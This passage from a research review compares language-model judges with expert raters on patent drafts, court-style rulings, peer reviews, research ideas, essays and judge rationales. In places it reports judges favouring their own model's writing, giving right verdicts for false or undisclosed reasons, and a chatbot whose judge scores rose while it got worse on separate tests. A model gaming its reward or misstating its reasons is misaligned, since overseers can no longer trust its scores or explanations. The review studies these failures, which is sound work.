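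The small number of drafts adds uncertainty. If the 22 drafts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.50 for the claims correlation of 0.10, and from 0.62 to 0.93 for figure quality. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference between claims and figures is unlikely to be due to chance. But the drafts are based on at most ten reports, so they are not fully independent and the true intervals are wider.

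A second attorney would have helped more than a few extra drafts. With only one, there is no measure of how closely experts agree with each other, and another attorney might also have correlated poorly with the first on claim strength. *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that US patent examiners vary widely in how often they grant patents, even though applications reach them more or less at random within a technical area. Prosecution resilience is also a forecast, since no examiner had yet seen these drafts. The correlation of 0.04 could come from a poor forecast by the judge, the attorney or both.

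The study reasonably supports using this judge to find drafts with weak figures or thin disclosure, after adjusting its scores. It does not support using the judge to choose between sets of claims, and it leaves open how far to trust the judge's preference for AI-written drafts. The judge scored most AI systems above the skilled human drafter, especially on disclosure and figures, where it was also most generous compared with the attorney. A constant bias would not affect that ranking, but a bias that was larger for AI-written drafts would. The same caution applies to revisions guided by the judge's feedback.

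### Judging claims alone

Two papers from 2025 are more encouraging about evaluating patent claims. Yoo, Xu and Cao developed PatentScore, a structured method for evaluating claims written by language models, and Koike-Akino and colleagues note that its scores correlated strongly with experts' ratings. *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims*, by Jiang, Scherz and Goetz, also used experts' ratings of generated claims on several dimensions.

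Both papers report assessments of isolated claims, while the attorney and the judge assessed claims as part of a complete application. A reader can check an isolated claim for clear wording, consistent terms and correct references to other claims. The claim's strength also depends on whether the description supports it, what earlier inventions disclosed, and how easily a competitor could design around it. A strong correlation on isolated claims may therefore be compatible with a weak one on claim strength. Claim quality may also have varied more in the 2025 work, which would make agreement easier.

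### Letters between examiners and applicants

A patent examiner sends the applicant an office action, a formal letter that allows or rejects the application's claims and gives reasons. The applicant can answer with a rebuttal. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) asked ten language models to write both kinds of letter, using the records of 480 recent US patents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then scored the letters from 1 to 10 on soundness, clarity, constructiveness, completeness and language style.

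Three doctoral students in intellectual property scored 100 of the office actions and 100 of the rebuttals, without knowing which model had written them. The judge's scores correlated 0.68 with theirs, and their scores correlated 0.73 with one another. If the 0.68 compares the judge with the students' average and the 0.73 compares pairs of students, the expert ceiling is about 0.81 by the formula given earlier, and the judge is further below it than the 0.73 suggests. The students were not practicing attorneys or examiners.

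Wang and colleagues also tried a much cruder measure, checking whether each letter reached the same decision as the real examiner. By Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures order pairs of items, this check agreed with the human scores as well as the judge did (0.45 for both). The judge's ordinary correlation with the human scores was much higher, at 0.68 against 0.49.

The average scores for office actions differ by criterion. The table shows the published scores averaged across the seven models whose letters the students read, for the version of the task where the models received the relevant prior art. The judge scored all the letters, while the students scored a sample.

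| Criterion | Judge | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Completeness | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Constructiveness | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Clarity | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Language style | 6.7 | 5.5 |

On average, the judge was about as severe as the students on soundness and completeness, but too generous on clarity and style. One might expect the opposite, that a model judge would be most reliable on style and too generous about substance. The judge did not mistake fluent letters for sound ones, though similar averages do not prove that it ranked the letters correctly, as the claim-strength scores show.

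The judge was less careful with rebuttals. It gave those by DeepSeek-V3.2 an average of 8.4, the second-highest of the seven models, while the students gave them 5.1, the second-lowest. The students' ranking is uncertain because the human sample had only about 14 rebuttals per model, but a gap of more than three points is hard to dismiss. A rebuttal that answers every objection in confident legal prose may look complete even if it would not persuade an examiner.

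One of the main conclusions in *PatRe* is that models are far better at answering objections than at finding them, but the judge's scores exaggerate the difference. The judge's average score for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 4.3 on office actions to 8.4 on rebuttals, while the students' average rose only from 4.3 to 5.1. The students did give GPT-5-mini a much higher average on rebuttals (6.9) than on office actions (3.6), so the conclusion may still be right for some models.

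The models' own office actions also help explain why prosecution resilience is hard to score. A judge of resilience has to anticipate an examiner's objections, and the models in *PatRe* did this badly, with the best reaching the real examiner's decision only about 53% of the time. Together, the models missed 49% of the cases where the examiner found the subject matter ineligible for a patent, and 40% of those where the examiner found that the invention was not new. They missed only 8% of obviousness rejections, but they often alleged obviousness when the examiner had not. Most of these models were small or inexpensive, and current leading models should do better.

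### Two judges with the same checklist

Using a different judge model can change the results even when the instructions stay the same. In November 2026, Jang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B simulate 14 patent examiners who differed in strictness, experience and specialization. Each examiner decided the same number of real cases that had gone to appeal, 100, which produced 1,400 written analyses.

Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then checked every analysis against five yes-or-no criteria: whether it used the right legal test, tied its conclusions to evidence, stayed consistent from one stage to the next, fitted the simulated examiner's profile, and led to the final decision. An analysis passed if it met at least four.

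Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.9% of the analyses and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70.1%. They gave the same verdict on 71.7%, but chance alone would produce 69.3% agreement at these pass rates, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.08. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 392 analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed, and passed only 4 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore failed nearly everything that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, which suggests the judges were not choosing failures at random.

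Most of the difference came from one legal point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that 99.6% of the analyses used the right legal test, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 44.9% did. GPT-5.6 Sol usually objected that an analysis had combined several earlier documents, or pointed to an obvious variation, to show that an invention was not new. In US law, an invention lacks novelty only if a single earlier document discloses all of it. Combining documents belongs to the separate question of obviousness. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems to have applied the law correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have accepted analyses that confused novelty with obviousness.

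Patent professionals have not yet settled the disagreement between the two judges. Jang and colleagues have planned for three of them to score 60 of the analyses. The checklist covers only coherence, and a coherent analysis can still reach the wrong result. Even so, a law firm that switched from one judge to the other would see its pass rate change by 28 percentage points with no change in the work.

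### Court-style rulings

The most extreme disagreement between a model judge and experts appears in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, November 2025). The paper tested whether three models could pass the entrance examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a ruling on a case. The official committee graded rulings by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model. GPT-4o, the model judge, graded the same rulings using criteria drawn from the committee's documents and a list of the correct legal findings.

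The scores below are for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, in that order.

| Criterion (maximum) | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the ruling (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic of the reasoning (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
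| Total (100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o's scores would have passed all three rulings comfortably, but the committee failed them all. The two differed most on legal provisions. The committee found that the rulings misapplied the law and that Claude 4 Sonnet's ruling cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4o gave each ruling 28 out of 30 points, although its list of correct findings included the articles that should have decided the main issues.

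GPT-4o gave all three rulings 8 points for language and style, but the committee gave Bielik's just 3, because it used no proper legal terminology and was too terse to follow. The scores were similar only for the rulings by GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, though Karp and colleagues describe the scores as broadly similar overall. GPT-4o may have matched the committee on those two only because both were competently written.

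Some of the defects that GPT-4o missed took little legal skill to find. Bielik's ruling lacked a complete header and signatures, and it was dated before the appeal it decided. The committee gave it 1 point out of 20 for structure, while GPT-4o gave it 15. The ruling was not fluently written, so fluency cannot explain GPT-4o's score.

Three rulings are far too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The committee also knew that AI had written the rulings, because the examination rules prevented a blind comparison. Its members said this had not influenced them. Their scores may still be somewhat harsh, but bias alone is an implausible explanation for a gap of 51 to 77 points. The members also said that the rulings looked convincing at first, and that they found the faults when they read closely.

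In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (January 2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal gave language-model judges a narrower decision about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a classifier to predict whether the court had found a violation of someone's rights, then used two automatic methods to pick out the passages that had supposedly led to each prediction. For ten cases, a legal expert also selected the passages that best supported a violation. A second expert read each of the 30 sets of passages and decided whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to establish one.

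Three open models from 2023 and 2024 were asked to make the same decisions. On sufficiency, without worked examples, Llama 3.1 70B reached a kappa of 0.40 with the expert, Mixtral 8x7B reached 0.22 and Gemma 2 27B reached −0.03. On support, the figures were 0.29, 0.03 and −0.23. The sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the best result ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Showing the models the expert's decisions on four similar cases raised Gemma's agreement on sufficiency to 0.20 and lowered Llama's to 0.30, but changes of that size could easily be due to chance.

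Many of these decisions should have been easy. One method often selected broken fragments, such as part of a date or a noun without a verb, and the expert rejected nine of its ten sets on both criteria. Low agreement on such material is a bad sign for these particular models. But the study used only 30 sets of passages and one expert, so it cannot show how well model judges handle human-rights law in general.

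### Is legal effect the dividing line?

Model judges may be able to assess how a legal document is written but not what it would achieve in law. The patent judge's assessments tracked the attorney's on figures but not on claim strength or prosecution resilience. GPT-4o's assessments of two rulings were close to the Polish committee's on language but far off on use of the law.

Difficulty with subtle legal reasoning does not explain several of the results. The patent judge tracked the attorney fairly well on disclosure strength, which is a legal matter because an application must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. In *PatRe*, the judge's average score was closer to the students' on legal and technical soundness than on clarity. GPT-4o also missed an impossible date, which takes no subtle legal reasoning to notice.

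Whether the evidence is in the document may better explain where the patent judge agrees with experts. A judge can assess disclosure by comparing the claims with the description, and figures by comparing them with both, but the draft doesn't contain a competitor's likely workaround or an examiner's future objection. This explanation is also incomplete, because GPT-4o had the correct provisions in its prompt and still gave full or nearly full credit to rulings that misapplied them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, flagged a confusion between two legal tests without being given the answer.

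The available studies cannot separate these explanations because their documents differ in many ways at once. A cleaner test would use the editing method described earlier to change a draft's legal effect, for example by adding one unnecessary limitation that makes a claim easy for competitors to avoid. If attorneys agreed that the change weakened the claim but the judge's score did not fall, neither differences in writing style nor a narrow range of drafts could explain the disagreement.

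## How judges compare with experts on peer reviews, research ideas and essays

Model judges have had some of their best results on research ideas and reports, where they have agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Their results on student essays look much worse, but part of that difference comes from how the researchers measured agreement.

### Research ideas

In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a database of findings from 256,227 AI papers to help language models propose new research. They used model judges to score thousands of proposals and checked the judges against experts on a sample of 72. The sample covered 12 areas of AI research and six idea-generating systems, all running GPT-6 Astra. Three experts scored the proposals for contribution, importance, novelty, novelty relative to the literature, soundness and overall quality,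 without knowing which system had produced them.

Averaged over the six criteria, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest correlation of the five judges, at 0.43. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra's scores match an expert's roughly as closely as two experts' scores match each other.

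That is correct if 0.59 is the judge's average correlation with each single expert. If it is the correlation with the average of all three, the comparison makes the judge look better than it is, because a fourth expert as good as the others would reach about 0.67 by the formula given earlier. Even then, 0.59 would be a good result. Liu and colleagues picked the four best-scoring competing systems for the sample, so the ideas were probably similar in quality, which would make them harder to rank.

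The exception was soundness, which Liu and colleagues define as whether the key assumptions are clear, the method suits the problem and the expected results follow. The experts agreed with one another least on this criterion, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them even less.

A further experiment found that adding detail to the description of an idea can raise its soundness score. The InsightPro system first writes a short card stating an idea, then a longer plan that keeps the core idea and adds technical detail and evidence. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored both versions. For ideas that several agents had worked on together, average soundness rose from 3.79 out of 5 for the cards to 4.08 for the plans, while importance fell slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed a description is and have little to do with the quality of the idea.

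This conclusion may be too strong. An argument with explicit assumptions is sounder by the paper's own definition, so some of the longer plans may have deserved their higher scores. But a mistaken idea might gain just as much from a detailed description. Only model judges scored the pairs, so it is unclear whether experts would also have scored the longer plans higher.

Soundness scores also depended on which model wrote the ideas and which one judged them. Liu and colleagues ran the same multi-agent system with Claude Opus 5.5 writing the ideas, which gives these average soundness scores:

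| | Judged by GPT-6 Astra | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 3.93 | 3.65 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.28 | 3.87 |

Each judge gave its own model's ideas the higher score, although neither was told where the ideas came from. Each also did so for contribution, importance and novelty, but by less than 0.2 points. This looks like self-preference, but the two models may instead apply different standards of soundness and write ideas that meet their own. The check against experts could not have revealed the problem, because GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas in it, and adding the same bonus to every score doesn't change a correlation.

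### Research reports

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tested a judge on longer work. They used an automated system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to run small experiments on research ideas and write reports. GPT-5.5 then picked the better of two reports. For comparison, they recruited 50 people online who had graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair, with five people judging each of 10 pairs.

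GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with a single expert. GPT-5.5 also matched the experts' majority choice on 8 of the 10 pairs.

With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The experts' agreement with each other was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When five people vote, 60% of the possible pairs of voters agree in a 4–1 split and 40% agree in a 3–2 split. Only two combinations of votes fit all the published figures. In both, the experts were divided on at least seven of the ten pairs, and a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched at most 76% of the individual choices. GPT-5.5 therefore did nearly as well as any judge could have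 on these reports, but they were a weak test because the experts agreed so little.

Artiles and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to compare short descriptions of ideas for originality and coherence, a task on which they had not checked it against experts. Ideas based on concepts chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro won 54.4% of their comparisons, while those based on concepts chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 won 48.9%. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated the ideas based on Claude's concepts higher, at an average of 4.03 out of 5 against 3.68. They were scoring overall quality rather than originality and coherence, and there were only ten ratings for each source, so this is not clear evidence that the judge was wrong. Still, a judge that agrees with experts on finished reports may not agree with them on the ideas behind those reports.

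### AI-written and expert peer reviews

The most one-sided result comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which collected 134 expert reviews of 124 unpublished manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside academics to help authors improve a draft before they submit it to a journal. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their reviews as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

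GPT-5.5 compared each expert review with an AI review of the same manuscript. It chose an overall winner, compared the two in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, and scored each review from 0 to 10. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that King and Worthington counted a win only when GPT-5.5 preferred the same review in both presentation orders.

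The AI review won all 132 pairs that had a consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two pairs, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in each area.

Three former editors of leading journals each judged 10 randomly selected pairs of reviews, without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, so the judge and the editors seem to have agreed about 87% of the time.

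However, a rule of always choosing the AI review would have agreed with the editors just as often, with a kappa of zero. GPT-5.5 almost certainly picked the AI review in the four cases where an editor preferred the expert's, so its agreement with the editors is not evidence that it can tell a good review from a poor one. The editors' choices are still good evidence that they found the AI reviews more useful.

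King and Worthington guarded against a preference for model-written text by choosing a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the AI reviews. They also ran two tests, one with the expert reviews rewritten in the AI's style and one comparing reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both.

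They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, which is valuable because it tests accuracy rather than style. EconoTimes reports 57 errors in 1,039 checks of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 errors in 956 checks of expert claims (15.9%).

GPT-5.5 made its overall choice from the two reviews alone, so it could easily have missed a criticism that was wrong or irrelevant. When King and Worthington later gave it the manuscript too, the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and the expert review never won in both presentation orders.

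The editors had not read the manuscripts either, so they could see whether a review was thorough, clear and constructive, but often could not have known whether it was right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also reports other academics' concern that the editors were not specialists in the papers' subjects. The editors may therefore have relied on some of the same features as the judge, such as thoroughness, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it would be if they had known the papers.

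In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in the *Nature* family of journals. They scored each criticism separately for correctness, significance and supporting evidence. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. According to a Carnegie Mellon University page about the project, GPT-5.2 equaled or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers.

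That is far from winning every time, but the two results may not conflict. Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model than GPT-5.2, and the best of several reviewers is harder to beat than a single reviewer. Comparing whole reviews may also favor the one that covers more, while checking each criticism reveals which ones are wrong. King and Worthington's check of claims counts against this last explanation, because the AI reviews did better on that check too.

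### Insights that experts already knew

In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026), judges and experts disagreed about what counts as insight. The researchers had a language model analyze collections of documents in machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy, 758 in all. They used a single prompt for one version of the analysis and a series of prompts for the other, instructing the model to bring out hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and argue against its own conclusions.

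Judges from three model families scored the structured version higher than the simple version in every field. Its advantage was 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2, and 7.6% to 26.9% with GLM-5. Four experts then compared the two without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and factually disciplined, one preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

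The judges favored the structured version most strongly for bringing out assumptions. The experts who preferred the simple version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. The paper's explanation is that specialists leave things unsaid because their readers already know them. A model that looks for unstated assumptions in specialist documents will therefore mostly find common knowledge, which a judge may mistake for a discovery. An analysis of hand surgery papers, for example, might point out that they all assume patients will do their exercises after an operation, which could seem perceptive to an outsider but be useless to a surgeon.

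The explanation is plausible, but four experts are too few to establish it. They are enough to make it doubtful that experts share the judges' nearly unanimous preference for the structured version. Judges from two model families picked that version 96.2% of the time without a rubric, so the rubric did not create the preference. A liking for longer or more organized text could have contributed to it.

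### Undergraduate essays

OpRaise, a study by the universities of Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges of 761 undergraduate essays. Students had submitted the essays between 2022 and 2025 for 87 assignments, including coursework, take-home papers and supervised exams. The models marked them under various instructions, some of which included the full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks, and required the model to give its reasoning before the mark. Zhang (2026) describes the results in *AI与人* ("AI and people"), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

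The models' marks fell in the same degree class as the human marks between 35% and 65% of the time, depending on the set-up. In Britain, 70 or above is usually a first, 60 to 69 an upper second and 50 to 59 a lower second, so marks of 60 and 69 count as agreement but 69 and 70 do not. Zhang doesn't report how often two human markers would choose the same class, so the models' rate can't be compared with the rate between experts.

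The models also avoided extreme marks. On average, they took a few points off an essay that people had given 75, and added a few to one that people had given 50. Zhang presents this as a bias, but a second human marker would do some of the same thing. Essays with very high marks have usually had some luck with the first marker, and a second marker is unlikely to repeat it. Suppose that marks average 62 and that two human markers' marks have the same spread and correlate 0.7. An essay to which the first marker gave 75 would get, on average,

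62 + 0.7 × (75 − 62) = 71

from the second, and an essay given 50 would get about 54. A better check is to compare the spread of the marks. A second person's marks would be about as spread out as the first person's, while those of a judge that avoids extremes would be bunched more closely together.

All three models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Strong students often write this way, so human marks probably rise with these features too, at least to some extent. One could test whether the judges overvalue them by comparing essays that received the same human mark, or by lengthening an essay without improving its argument. The models gave almost the same marks when they regraded an essay, but this is evidence only of reliability.

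The models' comments were three to eight times as long as the human markers' comments, so the researchers shortened them to match. Staff and students then struggled to tell which comments a model had written. A university that tested a judge by reading its comments could therefore trust its marks too much.

### What separates the good results from the bad

Some of the contrast comes from how agreement was measured. OpRaise counted exact matches between degree classes, while InsightPro used correlation, which ignores whether a judge is too generous or too harsh. Suppose essay marks follow a bell curve with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 8. A judge whose marks had the same average and spread, and correlated 0.59 with the human marks, would choose the same degree class only about half the time. With a correlation of 0.8, this would rise to a little over 60%. The essay judges may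 therefore have ranked work almost as well as GPT-6 Astra ranked research ideas, even though 35% to 65% accuracy sounds much worse than being as good as the experts.

Model strength also matters. In *InsightPro*, stronger judges agreed better with the experts on the same ideas. But newer models probably don't explain everything. GPT-5.4 was one of the essay judges, and GPT-5.5, which is only slightly newer, did well on research reports. GPT-6 Astra, the newest of these judges, still fell short on soundness.

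Judges agreed with experts more on the research ideas than on the essays, and differences in the range of quality don't explain why. A narrow range would make agreement harder, as it may have done for patent claims. The essays included both weak and first-class work, while the research ideas all came from one model and mostly from high-scoring systems, so agreement should have been easier on the essays.

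It also doesn't seem to matter much whether a person or a model wrote the work. Models wrote all the research ideas and reports on which the judges did well, but a model also wrote both versions of the structured analysis, where the experts did not share the judges' preference. Authorship is a more serious problem when a study compares human work with AI work, as King and Worthington's did, because a judge that just prefers model-written text will seem to recognize quality whenever the AI work is better.

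The criterion being judged explains more of the disagreement. Judges and experts disagreed most clearly on criteria that required knowing what a field takes for granted or deciding whether a technical argument holds up. Giving the judge relevant papers may not be enough, since GPT-6 Astra had them when it scored soundness. But the experts also found it hard to agree with each other on soundness, and both studies with good agreement were about AI research, which these models may know unusually well.

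King and Worthington could run a more informative test of their judge with the reviews they already have. Ten of their manuscripts received two expert reviews, and every manuscript received two AI reviews. Specialists who had read the manuscripts could choose the better review in each pair, and so could GPT-5.5. Because each pair would contain either two expert reviews or two AI reviews, a general preference for model-written text could not determine which review GPT-5.5 chose.

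## Testing whether the judge's stated reasons are sound and decide its score

A judge's rationale can contain bad reasons, such as praise for the headings of a patent draft whose central claim is false. An expert can spot these by reading the rationale. The rationale can also contain good reasons that had no effect on the score. Testing for this requires changing the work, or the information shown with it, and running the judge again.

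### Matching the judge's reasons to the experts'

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), a paper mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how many of an expert's reasons a judge also gives, which the researchers call rationale consistency. They started with HelpSteer3, a collection of paired chatbot answers in which expert annotators chose the better answer and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete reasons and dropped vague ones. The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven reasons.

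Each judge had to list its reasons, most important first, before giving a verdict. Every judge gave the same number of reasons, such as five, so that longer lists had no advantage. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, then matched the judge's reasons to the experts' reasons. It could use each reason only once, so a single broad remark could not count as several matches. The judge's score is the number of matches divided by the number of expert reasons, with partial credit for partial matches.

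Suppose experts give four reasons for rejecting the battery patent draft: the wiring is wrong, the claims leave out the cooling plate, a figure contradicts the text, and there is no test data. The judge lists the wiring first, then the headings, the tone, the missing test data and the length. It matches two of the experts' four reasons, so its rationale consistency is 0.5.

That figure ignores the order of the list. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their own judges, they rewarded them with average precision, which gives more credit for matches near the top. At each position with a match, divide the number of matches so far by the position. Then add the results and divide by the number of expert reasons. Here the matches are at positions 1 and 4:

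average precision = (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 4 = 0.375

Average precision would be 0.5 with matches at positions 1 and 2, but only 0.16 with matches at positions 4 and 5, so it suits a judge whose users will read only the first line or two of its rationale.

Across 19 models, the best rationale consistency was only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answers about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one comparison, a user had asked for short advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100. Both models chose the same answer as the expert. o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons, including that the losing answer left out the name and exceeded the limit. o3-mini matched none of them and instead praised the winning answer for its emoji and for a heading that said the ads were under 100 characters.

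A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would give. Experts may differ a good deal in their reasons. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026) compared the written justifications of two cybersecurity experts and two model judges, who had all rated the same 71 short explanations with the same rubric. The experts' justifications differed more in meaning than the models' did, even when the experts gave the same rating. Similar ratings therefore don't imply similar reasons, either among experts or between an expert and a judge. The expert ceiling applies to reasons as well as scores, and estimating it requires lists of reasons from at least two experts.

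Rationale consistency also leaves out the judge's unmatched reasons, so three false reasons lower the judge's score no more than three true ones that the expert omitted. Strict matching can also reject a sound reason because of its wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model that failed an explanation for lacking a standard phrase. An expert should therefore read a sample of the unmatched reasons and decide which are true.

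A model judge and an expert can give the same reason but weigh it very differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares model judges with examiners on essays from the Thai bar examination. On one essay, an examiner and Claude 4.6 Opus both noted that the candidate had not cited the decisive legal provision, but the examiner gave the essay 1.0 and Claude gave it 5.5.

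Despite these limits, the measure detects a problem relevant to training a judge on past expert scores. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3 model only for correct verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they instead scaled the reward for correct verdicts by how well the reasons matched, rationale consistency rose to 0.37. This training also improved verdicts on new material, with the 14-billion-parameter model reaching 79% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 70% when trained on verdicts alone.

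### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, also from February, used a simpler yes-or-no check: does the judge's rationale identify the main reasons in a reference rationale? Their measure of "spurious correctness" is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a mismatched rationale ÷ all correct verdicts

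In one example, someone is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason.

The table shows some of their results on HelpSteer3. The last column is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reason matched.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Verdict and reason both match |
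|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

These models look almost the same when compared only by their verdicts, but Lai and colleagues found that the difference in their reasons may matter once a judge's scores guide further work. They trained two copies of a smaller chatbot, one with scores from Qwen3-14B and the other with scores from RRM-32B, a model built for judging. Both copies earned steadily higher scores from their judges, but on separate tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other got worse. The two judges differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the decline. It is still a reason for caution when revising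 drafts until a judge scores them highly.

The exact percentages depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and checked the other models against them. Its own rate of spurious correctness was the lowest (5.6%), as expected when a model is compared with its own writing. It based its HelpSteer3 rationales on human reviewers' comments, but for the other two datasets it was given only a label showing which answer was right and supplied the reasons itself.

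### Experts who check the judge's reasons

Experts can also mark each of the judge's rationales as sound or unsound, so a good reason can count even if no expert had listed it. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinReasoning* for AI-written financial analysis, with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B as the judges. Two experts with five to ten years' experience in investment analysis and research reports reviewed 11,400 of the judges' outputs. For each one, they saw the question, a reference answer, the answer under review, the rubric, and the judge's score and explanation.

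The experts marked an output invalid if the judge ignored the rubric, invented a flaw, or rewarded fluency or length. A vague explanation that didn't support the score also counted against it. The experts' verdicts had a kappa of 0.79 on tasks about correcting errors and 0.76 on open-ended analysis.

These figures show only that the experts agreed with each other about which outputs were invalid, though Zhu and colleagues present them as support for the judges. The share of invalid outputs, about 7% for error correction and 13% to 15% for open-ended analysis, is more informative.

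Those shares may be too low, because the experts read the judge's explanation before making up their minds, and a fluent explanation can be persuasive. Having experts write down their own verdict and main reasons first would be safer. *Solver to System* (2026) checked a model that decides whether a justification names a real defect in a scientific simulation by having an expert fill in the same form for 20 cases without seeing the model's answers. The expert and the model agreed on 19.

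Experts should also make two separate judgments, one on whether the verdict is right and one on how good the reasoning looks. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, people rated how comprehensively models reasoned about human-rights cases. Across 60 pieces of reasoning, the ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model correctly predicted the court's decision.

### True reasons that do not decide the outcome

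A reason can be true and relevant without being decisive. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), from November, tested models' explanations of why a request had been refused. It changed exactly the facts that an explanation named, then checked whether the request would succeed. Many requests had several grounds for refusal. An explanation that named only one of them was true, but the request would still be refused if only that problem were fixed.

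Three model judges rated the reasons in 84% to 89% of these explanations as 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that worked from those that didn't, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. Anyone reviewing a judge's rationales should therefore ask whether changing the thing the judge names would change the score, which is most directly tested by making the change.

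A language model writes its output in order, so if the format puts the score before the rationale, the rationale cannot have affected the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* warns that this format produces invented reasons. Asking for the rationale first lets it influence the score, but the score may still depend on something the rationale leaves out.

### Labels that change the verdict but not the rationale

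Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, showed how large such an omission can be. In September 2025, they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added invented labels to each pair, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

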